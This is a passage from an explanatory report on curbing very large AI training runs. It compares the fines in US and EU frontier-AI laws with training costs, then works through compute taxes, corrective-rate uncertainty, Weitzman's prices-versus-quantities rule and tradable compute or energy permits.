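That the fine accrues daily matters more than its $1 million amount. A developer that skipped its audit for a month could owe $30 million for that violation alone, whereas a single $1 million fine might cost it less than the audit. The bill also lets the Attorney General ask a court to order compliance. A separate power to suspend dangerous models carries larger fines, up to $10 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

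One clause comes close to putting a price on training. It bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model until it has filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee. But the fee only has to cover the government's cost of running the register. The penalty for failing to register is $10,000 a day, so a developer that trained for 90 days without registering would owe $900,000 under that clause, less than 0.2% of the cost of the example run. Illinois also collects fees from developers, but such charges are meant to pay for administration and are no higher for more dangerous models.

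The bill would let officials raise the compute threshold by regulation but not lower it. They could exempt more models as large training runs became common, but if better algorithms let developers build equally dangerous models with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, Congress would have to pass a new law to cover them.

The FRONTIER Act had eleven co-sponsors by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), but its future is uncertain. Its original text would stop states from setting their own requirements for AI developers on independent audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risk. On 19 November Trahan released an outline that would let stricter state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame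 and colleagues, 2026) summarises a Politico report that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may proceed without him. Bills expire when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce the Act after the new Congress meets in January 2027.

The state laws stand until Congress acts, though President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court. The White House also opposed a Utah bill with the same 10^26 threshold, which died in the state's Senate in 2026 after the administration called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

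### Two bills with heavier penalties

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have based some fines on the cost of the compute used to train the model, valued at average cloud prices at the time of training. A court could have imposed up to 10% of that cost for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. These fines would have applied only when a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, so a developer would not have been fined just for training a very large model.

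A fine linked to compute is easier to set, because a court can estimate the cost of a training run more easily than a developer's private gain. It also rises with the size of the run, whereas a fixed fine becomes relatively smaller as runs grow. But like any charge based on the cost of training, it does not reflect the profit at stake.

SB 1047 would also have required developers to take safety precautions before training began, which is earlier than a duty to publish a report on release would apply. A developer that fine-tuned a covered model using more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP, at a cost of over $10 million, would have created a new covered model and taken on further duties for it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that a rule based on size and cost could miss smaller, specialised models that were just as dangerous.

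Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (AGORA, 2025). It would require developers who train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data or the model's parameters on request. Nobody could release such a model without complying.

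A developer that broke either rule would pay at least $1 million for each day of the violation. The bill sets no upper limit, whereas the FRONTIER Act caps the fine for neglecting its reporting and audit duties at $1 million a day for each violation. The ban on release could cost a developer far more than the fine, because it would stop sales of the model. The developer could still use the model internally, because the bill defines deployment as giving outsiders access.

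### Comparing the fines with the example run

The example run costs about $500 million, and the assumed private gain from crossing the threshold in the earlier illustration was $3 billion. The next table compares the fines with both amounts.

| Penalty | Amount | Share of the run's cost | Share of the private gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One violation in California | $1 million | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| One repeat violation in New York or Illinois | $3 million | 0.6% | 0.1% |
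| SB 1047, first serious violation | $50 million | 10% | 1.7% |
| SB 1047, later serious violation | $150 million | 30% | 5% |
| One year at $1 million a day | $365 million | 73% | 12% |
| EU fine at a turnover of $40 billion | $1.2 billion | 240% | 40% |

Only the EU fine exceeds the cost of the run, and even that would leave a developer with more than half of its gain. A developer would need a turnover of $100 billion for a 3% fine to reach $3 billion. If the chance of detection were 50%, it would need $200 billion for the expected fine to be that large. A conglomerate with sales of $400 billion could face a $12 billion fine because the percentage applies to all its sales, including those unrelated to AI. A start-up with no sales would face a maximum fine of €15 million.

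The table also overstates how strongly these fines discourage large runs. A developer can train a model of any size and avoid every fine by doing the required paperwork and safety work. A company considering neglecting a duty weighs the fine against the money it would save on compliance, which is usually far less than $3 billion. A fine of a few million dollars may therefore be enough to make a company publish a report, even though it is far too small to deter training.

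State fines could add up if a developer broke several rules or broke one repeatedly. A developer that filed no reports would also attract hostile publicity and lawsuits, which may worry its board more than a $1 million fine. But the developer can avoid both risks by complying with the law, so they too give it no reason to train a smaller model.

### Could the cost of compliance deter anyone?

Developers that never break the law still pay to comply with it. Suppose, for illustration, that the duties cost a developer $30 million a year, enough for sixty specialists at $400,000 each and a $6 million audit. That is 6% of the cost of the example run and 1% of the assumed gain, so it would not stop a leading developer.

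Like the fixed fine in the earlier example, this cost creates a small notch for a developer that wants to go only slightly above the threshold. If compute again costs $1 million per 10^24 FLOP and each doubling is worth a fixed amount to the developer, a $30 million burden at 10^26 FLOP changes the decision only for developers whose preferred run is between 10^26 and about 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP. They would do better to stop at the threshold. A developer that wanted to train at 5 × 10^26 FLOP would pay the $30 million and do so.

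The same burden matters more at the EU's lower threshold, where a training run costs only about $10 million. It would keep developers below the threshold if they would otherwise train at up to about 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The EU's duties also have no minimum revenue, so they can apply to a small company that has raised enough money to train one model above the threshold. A small company outside Europe could sell elsewhere first and enter the European market once its revenue could cover compliance.

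American lawmakers have mostly removed this effect for new entrants. A start-up that trained the example run but earned less than $500 million a year would be exempt from California's framework requirement. Under the FRONTIER Act, the $500 million run would account for only half the spending needed to reach the second tier. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, says in a statement on Capitol Releases that the bill focuses on a "handful of companies". The revenue and spending thresholds protect competition, but they also remove most of any deterrent effect that compliance costs might have had on small companies.

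The laws also give large companies that have crossed the threshold hardly any financial reason to limit their next training run. These companies have already paid much of the fixed cost, which includes writing a framework, hiring an auditor and registering. Each new model needs its own tests and report, but the list of duties is the same at 5 × 10^27 FLOP as at 5 × 10^26.

Industry groups give more weight to compliance costs. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, argued that conflicting state rules fall hardest on smaller businesses and could drive some services out of a state (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His examples were mainly rules on age verification and differing definitions of AI products, which affect many companies that never train a large model. The association also estimates that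 a single national standard would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue from assumed faster adoption of AI, so the estimate can't be used to work out what crossing a compute threshold costs a developer.

Delay could cost a developer far more than paperwork. In the earlier illustration based on Gan's model, reaching the goal a month sooner was worth about $10 billion to a lab with $400 billion at stake. A duty that delayed development by a month could therefore cost such a lab more than any fine in the table. Current laws cause few such delays. The EU requires developers to notify the Commission but not to get its permission to train, and California lets a developer publish its transparency report on the day it releases the model.

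The Hawley–Blumenthal bill might slow developers more, because they would have to join the testing programme before release. It sets no deadline for the government's tests, but it does not require a model to pass them. The length of any delay would depend on what officials demanded as proof of participation. A slow programme might discourage some releases, but it would affect a company less if it mainly wanted the model for its own research.

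### Have developers kept models below a line?

If crossing a threshold were expensive, some developers would train models just below it, as French firms stopped at 49 employees. Few developers publish how much compute they use for training, so outsiders can seldom tell whether this is happening. A model below the threshold is only weak evidence of avoidance, because the developer may have had no use for more compute.

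An Anthropic co-founder said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, which would put them below the thresholds in California, New York and Illinois. But he linked recent progress more to better algorithms than to compute, which would explain the smaller runs without any legal motive. Anthropic also publicly supported SB 53. Under that law, a single model above the threshold would make it a frontier developer, so keeping its other models below that level would save it some reports but probably not the expense of a safety framework.

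Chip designers have adjusted products to stay below a threshold when crossing it had heavier consequences. In 2022 the US government restricted exports to China of powerful chips that could exchange data at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 chip slowed to 400 gigabytes a second. Crossing that threshold meant losing sales unless the government granted a licence, whereas crossing 10^26 FLOP in California means publishing more documents. The A800 shows that AI companies will design products to stay below a threshold when crossing it costs them enough, but it isn't evidence that they have done so in response to the much lighter duties on training.

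The new transparency reports may not show whether models cluster just under a compute threshold. The FRONTIER Act requires them to include details such as a model's release date, languages, intended uses and risk assessments, but not its training compute. The EU's AI Office can more easily look for a cluster just under 10^25 FLOP, because providers of most general-purpose models must record the compute they used and give the office the figure on request.

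## How would a tax on training compute work, and what is wrong with it?

A tax on training compute would charge developers according to the size of their training runs. "Compute tax" became a familiar phrase in American politics in 2026, but most people who used it wanted to raise money from AI companies or slow the loss of jobs. A tax meant to discourage very large training runs has a different purpose, and many objections to one kind of tax do not apply to the other.

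The economist Simon Johnson, a Nobel laureate, told the Wall Street Journal that a compute tax was "a sensible policy lever" for slowing automation, according to the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank. The economist Nathan Zorzi made a similar case in Dartmouth's *Study: Slowing Down Automation May Have Economic Benefits* (2022). He argued that firms automate when it is profitable, without considering the harm to workers who lose their jobs. Zorzi and his co-author concluded that automation should proceed at half its current speed, and Zorzi wanted governments to tax automation while displaced workers retrained.

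Other supporters mainly want to raise revenue. About three-quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from labour, according to Hindustan Times' *How the AI boom could worsen the rich world's fiscal crunch*, so a shift of income from workers to the owners of machines could leave the government short of money. Representative Greg Casar, in *Tax AI, Create Jobs*, calls for a tax that would both slow job losses and fund a jobs programme. Senator Ron Wyden has drafted a tax on data centres' receipts.

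None of these taxes depends on how large a training run was. A company that replaces its call centre with a chatbot cuts the same number of jobs whether the model took 10^25 FLOP to train or 10^27.

### Taxing chips, services or training runs

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, distinguish between taxing computing stock and taxing the services that AI provides. A tax on chips and data centres is a tax on capital and discourages investment. A tax on the tokens that a model generates works like a sales tax if only final consumers pay it. Korinek and Lockwood would tax final services while people do most of the consuming. They would tax computing stock mainly if autonomous AI systems came to produce most of the economy's output and consume a growing share of it.

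The paper advises exempting AI development from compute taxes, so a tax that followed its advice would not apply to training runs. But according to a footnote, the paper is about raising revenue and does not analyse taxes that steer behaviour or reduce risks to human survival. Its advice therefore doesn't settle whether governments should tax dangerous training runs.

Taxing chips is a clumsy substitute for taxing training runs. If a government charged $1,000 a year for every H100-equivalent, the tax on the 1.74 million that OpenAI used at the end of 2025 would be about $1.7 billion a year. The training run for xAI's Grok 4 took 246 million chip-hours, or the work of about 28,000 chips for a year. The tax on that run would be $28 million, less than 6% of what the computing cost. The rest of the tax on a developer's chips would fall on serving customers, experiments and anything else the chips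 did.

A tax on services could make the problem worse. Brian Slesinsky proposed a small tax on every API call (a program's request to a language model). Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy* that companies would then try to get as much as possible out of each call. That would favour training one very powerful model over making many calls to smaller ones.

### Two early designs

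Mowshowitz instead proposed a tax on training runs that rises more than proportionally with model size, compute and data. He did not specify a rate. He argued that this tax would be easier to enforce than one on use, because officials would have far fewer targets to watch and could ask whether the developer of any model in use had paid.

Other people had suggested taxing data well before the current boom, as Marquette University's *Can tax policy help us control artificial intelligence* (2025) points out. In 2023 Sammet and Wale worked out a formula for a "data tax" at a hackathon on slowing progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broadly human abilities. In its simplest form, the formula is

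tax = rate × parameters × bytes of training data.

The rate varies with the type of data, and models below a certain size are exempt. In an example, Sammet and Wale assumed that ChatGPT had 175 billion parameters and 45 terabytes of training text, and chose a rate that would produce a tax of $1 billion. That rate is about $1.3 × 10^-16 per parameter per byte. The tax would have been 200 times their estimate of the training run's cost, while the tax on a small model for detecting skin cancer would have been very low.

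Multiplying parameters by data also gives the standard estimate of training compute, so this version is close to a flat tax on FLOP. But the tax owed depends heavily on how officials count the data. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, say that GPT-3, the model behind the example, learned from about 240 billion distinct tokens. At roughly four bytes a token, that is about one terabyte, which would reduce the tax from $1 billion to about $21 million. The gap probably arises because developers discard much of their raw text before training.

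### A flat rate and a rising rate

The flat tax described earlier charges $1 million for each 10^24 FLOP above a threshold of 10^26, or $400 million for the example run. A rising tax with the same threshold could instead charge

$100 million × (C/T − 1)^2,

where C is the training compute of the run and T is the threshold. The example run is five times the threshold, so its developer would pay $100 million × 4^2, or $1.6 billion.

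| Training run (FLOP) | Cost of computing | Flat tax | Rising tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 × 10^26 | $150 million | $50 million | $25 million |
| 2 × 10^26 | $200 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| 5 × 10^26 (example run) | $500 million | $400 million | $1.6 billion |
| 10^27 | $1 billion | $900 million | $8.1 billion |
| 2.5 × 10^27 | $2.5 billion | $2.4 billion | $57.6 billion |

The two taxes come to the same total for a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The rising tax is lower for smaller runs and higher, by a quickly growing amount, for larger ones. A developer considering a larger run will care most about the charge on the next 10^24 FLOP. Under the flat tax, that charge is always $1 million. Under the rising tax, it starts at zero, passes $1 million at 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP and reaches $8 million at the size of the example run.

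The flat tax halved the training runs of the two invented developers in the earlier comparison of fines and taxes. The rising tax would cut the large developer's run from 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP to 2.9 × 10^26, and the smaller developer's from 4.3 × 10^26 to 1.7 × 10^26. The large developer would also pay less than under the flat tax, about $380 million compared with $620 million, because it would train a much smaller model to avoid the steepest charges.

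A developer that expects a larger private gain might pay either tax. If the example run offered a private gain of $3 billion, as assumed earlier, its developer would still profit after paying $1.6 billion in tax. To make that run unprofitable, the formula would have to start from about $190 million instead of $100 million.

Sammet and Wale point out that a steeply rising tax can fall sharply when developers find more efficient methods. Suppose officials believe a dangerous model needs a certain number of parameters and set the tax at that size to $1 trillion, which nobody can pay. If a better method then produces the same abilities with half the parameters, a proportional tax would still be $500 billion, but an exponential one might be only $1 million. The rising tax in the table is much less steep but has the same weakness. If a developer could match the example run with half the compute,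 its bill would fall by 86% under the rising tax, from $1.6 billion to $225 million, and by 63% under the flat one.

The government would also have to decide whether to move the threshold. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) predicts that the 10^26 threshold will rise over time so that it affects only a few systems. If it rose to 5 × 10^26, the developer would owe no tax on the example run.

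A commenter on Sammet and Wale's proposal suggested taxing only models with, say, at least 30% as many parameters as the largest one, so that the threshold would rise as the largest models grow. The commenter reasoned that the first company to train a more capable model creates most of the risk, while a company that catches up adds little. A moving threshold makes sense if the main danger is a race to the frontier. If the danger is that too many people can obtain a model capable of helping to build a weapon, later developers matter too, and the threshold should stay fixed or fall as algorithms improve.

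### Setting the rate

The economist Arthur Pigou argued in 1920 for taxes that make people pay for the harm they cause to others. For a training run that might lead to a disaster, the calculation would be

corrective charge = added probability of disaster × damage to others + other expected harm − benefits to others.

Suppose the last two terms cancel out. The table shows what the developer of one training run would owe under different assumptions. For comparison, $100 trillion is a little less than the world economy produces in a year.

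| Added probability of disaster | Damage of $1 trillion | Damage of $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $1 million | $100 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | $100 million | $10 billion |
| 1 in 100 | $10 billion | $1 trillion |

The highest charge is a million times the lowest, and no existing data can rule out most of that range. Faivre and Cen call estimates of the probability and harm "inherently speculative". The $400 million flat tax on the example run would be correct if the run added a 1 in 250,000 chance of a $100 trillion disaster, but nobody can rule out a chance a hundred times larger or smaller.

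Even if the probability of catastrophe were known, people would disagree about how much risk is worth taking for faster growth. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), named after the slang for someone's estimate of the chance that AI destroys humanity, models the decision of a government that cares about everyone's welfare. If the government is as risk-averse as the paper considers realistic, it would avoid developing AI able to transform the economy in nearly every scenario unless the AI was almost completely safe. The matching tax would be high enough to amount to a ban. If the government is less risk-averse, the case for stopping is weaker, but the paper still concludes that society spends too little on safety research.

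Whether the tax rate should be flat or rising is just as uncertain as how high it should be. A flat rate is right if each extra FLOP adds the same expected harm, and a rising rate is right if expected harm grows faster than compute. Mowshowitz wanted a rising rate because he believes the potential harm has no limit. The rising tax above uses a square only as an illustration, and no measurement supports a square over a cube.

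Officials could adjust the rate of a tax on automation as they learned more. Choi and Connell (2026), in *AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation*, found that a fixed AI tax designed for a world where AI replaces workers does serious damage if AI makes workers more productive instead. They propose taxing automation when real wages fall and subsidising it when real wages rise. Officials setting a tax to reduce catastrophic risk would have no equivalent of wage figures to guide them, because years without a disaster reveal little about the chance of one.

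Some proposals would tax something other than compute. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) suggests a tax equal to a system's revenue multiplied by its degree of misalignment, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how far the system departs from what people want. If a model earned $3.5 billion and its misalignment was 0.2, its developer would owe $700 million. This tax targets the harm directly, but it needs a measure of misalignment that regulators and developers would accept. It would also collect nothing on a dangerous model that its developer used internally but never sold.

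Faivre and Cen suggest taxing the unusually high profits of the largest developers, because a size threshold gives companies a reason to reorganise to avoid it. They concede that such a tax does not put a price on any particular harm. A developer that keeps the same share of its profits whatever it trains still earns most from its most profitable run. They also say that a tax on inputs is often the better choice when training a large model is itself the source of harm, which supports taxing compute even if companies can reorganise to avoid the threshold.

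### Does taxing an input waste output?

The best-known economic objection rests on a 1971 result by Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees. They showed that, under certain conditions, a government should tax what people finally buy and not the goods that companies use to make other goods, so that companies can produce as cheaply as possible.

Suppose a drug company can screen a batch of molecules with $100 of computing or $130 of laboratory work. Without a tax, it chooses computing. A 50% tax raises the price of computing to $150, so the company switches to the laboratory. The screening now uses $130 of resources instead of $100, and the government collects no revenue from the tax.

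In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht applies this result to AI. Companies use computing for drug discovery, weather forecasting, fraud detection and much else, and a tax would raise the cost of all of it. He adds that a tax on data centres would hurt the workers it was meant to protect, because companies would invest less and wages would fall. Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer* quotes Korinek and Lockwood comparing a tax on computing resources to a tax on steel during the industrial revolution.

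These are good reasons not to use a general compute tax to raise money, but they do not settle whether to tax an input that itself causes harm. If the $100 of computing also did $50 of damage to other people, its real cost would be $150, and the switch to the laboratory would save society $20. Korinek and Lockwood list taxes on harmful side effects among the standard lessons of public finance, because such taxes can make the economy more efficient. They also report work by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz showing that a government can be right to discourage technologies that replace workers when it is costly to compensate the losers in other ways. That supports Johnson's argument for slowing automation, although the effect fades once labour has lost most of its value.

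A threshold reduces the waste, because a weather service that trains a modest model would owe nothing under either tax in the example. Developers would also pay only once per model, so the tax would raise the price of each use less than a token tax would, although they would still need to expect to earn the tax back.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, worries more about growth. Its *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* cites a forecast that American productivity will grow by only 1.4% a year between 2025 and 2035, compared with more than 3% in many years of the 1960s. It argues that AI is needed to close the gap and warns that a tax would push investment abroad.

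The growth objection also applies to a corrective tax, and its strength depends on how much activity the tax discourages. CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth* (2026) reports an estimate by the consultancy Capital Economics that a 10% annual drop in AI spending would take about 0.1% off US growth. About four of the largest technology companies will spend around $800 billion in 2026, and the example run costs less than a thousandth of that, so cancelling a few such runs would barely affect investment directly. The larger loss would be whatever the bigger models might have discovered or made cheaper, which ITIF does not estimate.

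### Could the right tax be a subsidy?

The formula for a corrective charge subtracts benefits to others, and Albrecht argues that these could be large enough to make the right tax negative. Chip makers get better at their work as they produce more, and later buyers gain from the lower prices. Computing also resembles steam power or electricity, which led to inventions in other industries that the original producers were never paid for. But Albrecht admits that Nvidia may already capture most of the gains from making chips, and he distrusts arguments from side effects in general because people can claim side effects for anything.

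If the benefits come from making chips or from using finished models, a government can support those activities and still tax the largest training runs. The objection is stronger when the benefits come from the large run itself. Suppose the example run carried an expected harm of $1.4 billion but also taught other developers and scientists things worth $1 billion, for which they paid nothing. The right charge would be $400 million rather than the full $1.4 billion. Companies share fewer of their methods than they once did, which reduces this kind of benefit. Any estimate of the benefits would also be nearly as speculative as the estimate of the harm.

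### What counts as taxable compute?

Albrecht asks whether a law would tax a chip that renders a video game or a phone that corrects spelling. A narrow definition of taxable compute would let companies avoid the tax by relabeling their work, and a broad one would tax everything with a processor. Every exemption, such as one for medical research, would attract lobbyists.

A high threshold would exempt the phones and games. One Nvidia A100 chip would have to run at full speed for about 10,000 years to perform 10^26 FLOP. There would still be disputes about which operations belong to the same run. If a developer divided the example run into two stages and the law taxed each stage separately, the developer would owe $450 million under the rising tax instead of $1.6 billion. With five stages of 10^26 FLOP each, it would owe nothing, even under the flat tax.

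The law would therefore have to add up all the compute that goes into a model, including work on earlier versions. Sammet and Wale proposed that a model should count as new only if its training starts from random or identical parameters, which would prevent a developer from resetting the tax by changing a few numbers in an old model. But if smaller companies that adapt somebody else's large model inherited its compute total, they would pay the highest tax rates on a small amount of further training. Faivre and Cen warn that a tax on any form of training would discourage such adaptations, some of which make a model more suitable for its purpose.

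Lawmakers would also have to decide who pays. A cloud provider could collect the tax from the developers that rent its chips, as a shop collects sales tax from its customers. But if the tax applied only to rented computing, large companies could avoid it by building their own data centres. To prevent this, Faivre and Cen propose a charge per unit that also covers a company's internal use.

### Revenue or restraint

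In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, written for the Tax Policy Center, Gordon and Patel argue that an AI tax cannot both raise much money and slow AI down much, because a tax that sharply reduces an activity leaves little of it to tax. They add that revenue from a tax on training compute would shrink anyway as developers learned to train more efficiently. They would rather tax capital income more effectively, since much of the profit from AI is likely to take that form.

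The two invented developers show how sharp the conflict can be:

| | Flat tax | Rising tax |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue if neither developer changed its run | $1.7 billion | $19 billion |
| Revenue after both adjust their runs | $0.7 billion | $0.4 billion |

The rising tax would raise $19 billion if developers didn't respond to it, but only $0.4 billion once they did. That is less than the flat tax would raise, because the rising tax deters more training. A government that had promised the $19 billion to displaced workers would have about 2% of it, or a little over a dollar for each person in the US. Korinek, who now works at Anthropic according to the Hindustan Times article, similarly told the Wall Street Journal that compute taxes would raise only "a little bit of money".

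ITIF also objects that, by its calculation, labour's share of national income would have to fall by 5 percentage points in a single year before tax revenue declined, whereas the share has fallen by about 0.1% a year over the past 73 years. It adds that at most 8% of jobs are at high risk of automation. If these claims are right, they weaken the case for Casar's tax, but they are not relevant to a tax meant to prevent a disaster. Low revenue from that kind of tax would be a sign of success if it resulted from smaller training runs rather than evasion.

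Even a small tax yield could pay for supervision. Faivre and Cen report that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main office for testing advanced models, was due to receive up to $10 million in the 2026 fiscal year. The $0.4 billion from the rising tax is about forty times that. But the revenue would be unreliable, because a single cancelled training run could remove most of it. An agency that depended on the tax might also become reluctant to see training runs shrink.

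Low revenue could also make the tax harder to pass. Faivre and Cen see an advantage in Congress's ability to pass tax bills through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. But under the Byrd rule, senators can object to a provision whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to another aim. Opponents could use that rule against a tax designed to stop nearly every training run it applied to.

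## Would a cap with tradable permits work better than a tax?

Under cap-and-trade, a government decides how much of an activity to allow, issues permits for that amount and lets companies trade them at a price set by the market. Under a tax, the government sets the price and companies decide how much of the activity to do. Most experience with caps comes from pollution, especially from the European Union's carbon market, which opened in 2005.

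Suppose the two invented developers from the tax example now need a permit for every operation, and the government gives each of them permits for 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Each doubling of compute is worth $1 billion to the large developer and $0.3 billion to the small one. The large developer would pay up to $3.8 million for permits covering another 10^24 FLOP, while the small one would lose only about $0.4 million by giving them up. They trade until the next permit is worth the same to both, at a price of about $2.1 million per 10^24 FLOP.

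| | Permits received (FLOP) | Run after trading (FLOP) | Gain from the trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer | 3 × 10^26 | 4.6 × 10^26 | $117 million |
| Smaller developer | 3 × 10^26 | 1.4 × 10^26 | $170 million |
| Both | 6 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^26 | $287 million |

In this example, the large developer ends up with 77% of the compute no matter how the government first divides the permits. If the government auctioned the permits instead, the runs would be the same size, but the government would collect about $1.3 billion.

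### Weitzman's rule

A tax of $2.1 million per 10^24 FLOP on every operation would produce exactly the same two runs. In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities*, showed that the choice between a price and a quantity matters only when the government is uncertain. Here the government might misjudge how valuable compute is to developers:

| Value of compute to developers | Total under the tax (FLOP) | Total under the cap (FLOP) | Permit price per 10^24 FLOP |
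|---|---|---|---|
| Half what the government expected | 3 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^26 | $0.6 million |
| As expected | 6 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^26 | $2.1 million |
| Twice what it expected | 1.2 × 10^27 | 6 × 10^26 | $5.3 million |

Weitzman worked out which mistake costs society more. In terms of compute, his result is

advantage of a tax over a cap = σ² × (c − b) / 2c².

Here c is how quickly the cost of holding back rises with each further cut in compute, b is how quickly the benefit of further cuts falls, and σ² measures the government's uncertainty about the cost. If b is larger than c, the result is negative and the cap is better. More uncertainty about costs increases the loss from choosing the wrong policy.

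If danger rises sharply once compute passes some level, b is very large. Suppose training were fairly safe up to a total of 8 × 10^26 FLOP and very dangerous beyond it. The tax in the table would let developers pass that point if compute turned out to be twice as valuable as expected, while the cap would hold them below it. Weitzman's example is the amount of pollution that makes a river just unfit for swimming, and he wrote that in such situations it "doesn't pay to 'fool around' with prices".

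If harm instead rises evenly with compute, a tax is better. Suppose each 10^24 FLOP does $2.1 million of harm. When compute proves twice as valuable as expected, the cap makes developers give up computing worth $5.3 million after costs to avoid $2.1 million of harm. With a tax, they could do the computing and pay the charge. The tax's advantage is greatest when c is twice b. Beyond that it shrinks, because developers with very steep costs barely change their runs in response to a tax, so the two instruments give nearly the same result.

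Uncertainty about the harm does not appear in the formula because it makes a tax and a cap miss the best outcome by a similar amount. This helps when estimates of the harm differ by a factor of a million. But Weitzman found an exception when the costs and benefits of limiting training rise together. If a breakthrough makes large runs both more profitable and more dangerous, developers facing a tax will train more just when training is more dangerous, which strengthens the case for a cap.

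On the other hand, nobody knows where a danger point for AI would be. For a government that thinks it lies somewhere between 10^26 and 10^28 FLOP, expected harm rises gradually across that range, even if the actual harm would come all at once. This weakens the case for a cap, which is most attractive to someone with a fairly definite idea of where the danger begins.

Weitzman also found that a uniform tax does better than fixed individual quotas when many producers have independent costs, because those that can cut back cheaply do most of the cutting. Leading AI developers are few and use similar chips and methods, so their costs probably rise and fall together, making them more like a single producer. Like a tax, tradable permits shift cuts to the developers that can make them most cheaply, as the two-developer example shows.

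### Permits weighted by risk

Joel Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, proposed a permit system for AI in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (February 2026). A regulator would define high-stakes training runs by their compute and related signs of capability, then cap the total compute available for them in each period. Developers would need tradable permits for these runs. The regulator would conduct random audits and penalize repeated violations more heavily.

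The number of permits a run needs would also depend on its safety. Independent evaluators would assess a developer's safeguards and the risk of misuse, and their findings would set a multiplier:

permits needed = training compute × risk multiplier.

Christoph gives no figures. The example run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would need permits for 4 × 10^26 FLOP at a multiplier of 0.8, and for 7.5 × 10^26 at 1.5. With permits at $2.1 million per 10^24 FLOP, the safer developer would pay about $850 million and the less safe one about $1.6 billion, so better safeguards would save roughly $740 million. Neither a flat compute tax nor an ordinary cap gives developers this reason to spend money on safety, though a government could apply the same multiplier to a tax.

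The drawback is that the cap no longer fixes the physical total. If the government issued permits for 6 × 10^26 FLOP, developers could train 7.5 × 10^26 with a multiplier of 0.8 but only 4 × 10^26 with a multiplier of 1.5. If the government chose the cap because it feared a danger point at 7 × 10^26 FLOP, developers could legally pass that point. The government could prevent this by setting a minimum multiplier of 1, so that bad ratings would still reduce the total but good ones could not raise it.

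The evaluators would also have to rate a run before the model existed, presumably from the developer's precautions and earlier models. Developers would press for lenient ratings, since lowering a rating from 1.5 to 0.8 would be worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Christoph compares his permits to bank capital rules, which require more capital against riskier assets, and accepts that those rules also involve trade-offs between measurability, gaming and enforcement.

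Christoph wants to "make compliance cheaper than evasion", which requires large penalties if audits are rare. If audits catch one evader in ten, the penalty for training the example run without permits would have to exceed $8.5 billion at the lower multiplier and about $16 billion at the higher one. Developers with the worst safety ratings would have the most to gain by cheating, so a regulator should audit them more often.

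### Permits for running models or building hardware

Two researchers proposed a different kind of cap-and-trade in 2026. It would limit the electricity that large companies use to run finished models, and its purpose is to make AI more efficient and less polluting. Companies would receive free allowances each year according to the formula

allowance = computing output × energy benchmark × assistance factor.

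Output is the number of operations a company performs, and the benchmark is the energy an efficient company needs for each operation. The government could use the assistance factor to favour companies that use clean power or to penalise past violators. Suppose two companies each perform 100 units of computing, the benchmark is 0.9 units of energy per unit of computing, and the assistance factor is 1. Both receive 90 allowances. A company that needs 0.6 units of energy per unit of computing uses 60 allowances and can sell 30, while one that needs 1.2 uses 120 and must buy 30.

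The researchers also offer a proof that companies would compute less under this system. They assume that a company performing x operations has an error of 1/x^k, where k measures how fast errors fall with compute, and pays a for each operation. The company minimises the error plus the cost by choosing

x = (k / a)^(1/(k + 1)).

Once allowances have a price, each operation also uses up something that the company could have sold for b. The best choice becomes

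x = (k / (a + b))^(1/(k + 1)),

which is smaller whenever b is above zero. With k = 1 and both a and b at 0.01, for instance, the company cuts its computing from 10 units to about 7.1. In the researchers' simulations, companies computed less at every cost they tried, whether they held the allowance price fixed or let it rise with the cost of computing. Companies also ended up better off than without the scheme if they received enough free allowances.

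This proof is less informative than it sounds, because a tax of b would reduce computing by the same amount, and because the proof assumes a positive allowance price instead of deriving one from supply and demand. It also treats each company's allowance as fixed, although the formula grants more to companies that compute more. The formula therefore weakens their incentive to cut back, and the scheme doesn't fix a total as Weitzman's quantity limit does.

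The researchers chose not to cap training because they thought a limit on all AI computing would be harsh, unrealistic and bad for leading research. They also point out that AI companies earn most of their revenue from running models, which produces a large share of AI's emissions. These are sensible reasons for an environmental policy, but the scheme would require no allowances for the example run. It might encourage longer training, since a developer can reduce the compute needed for each answer by training a smaller model on more data.

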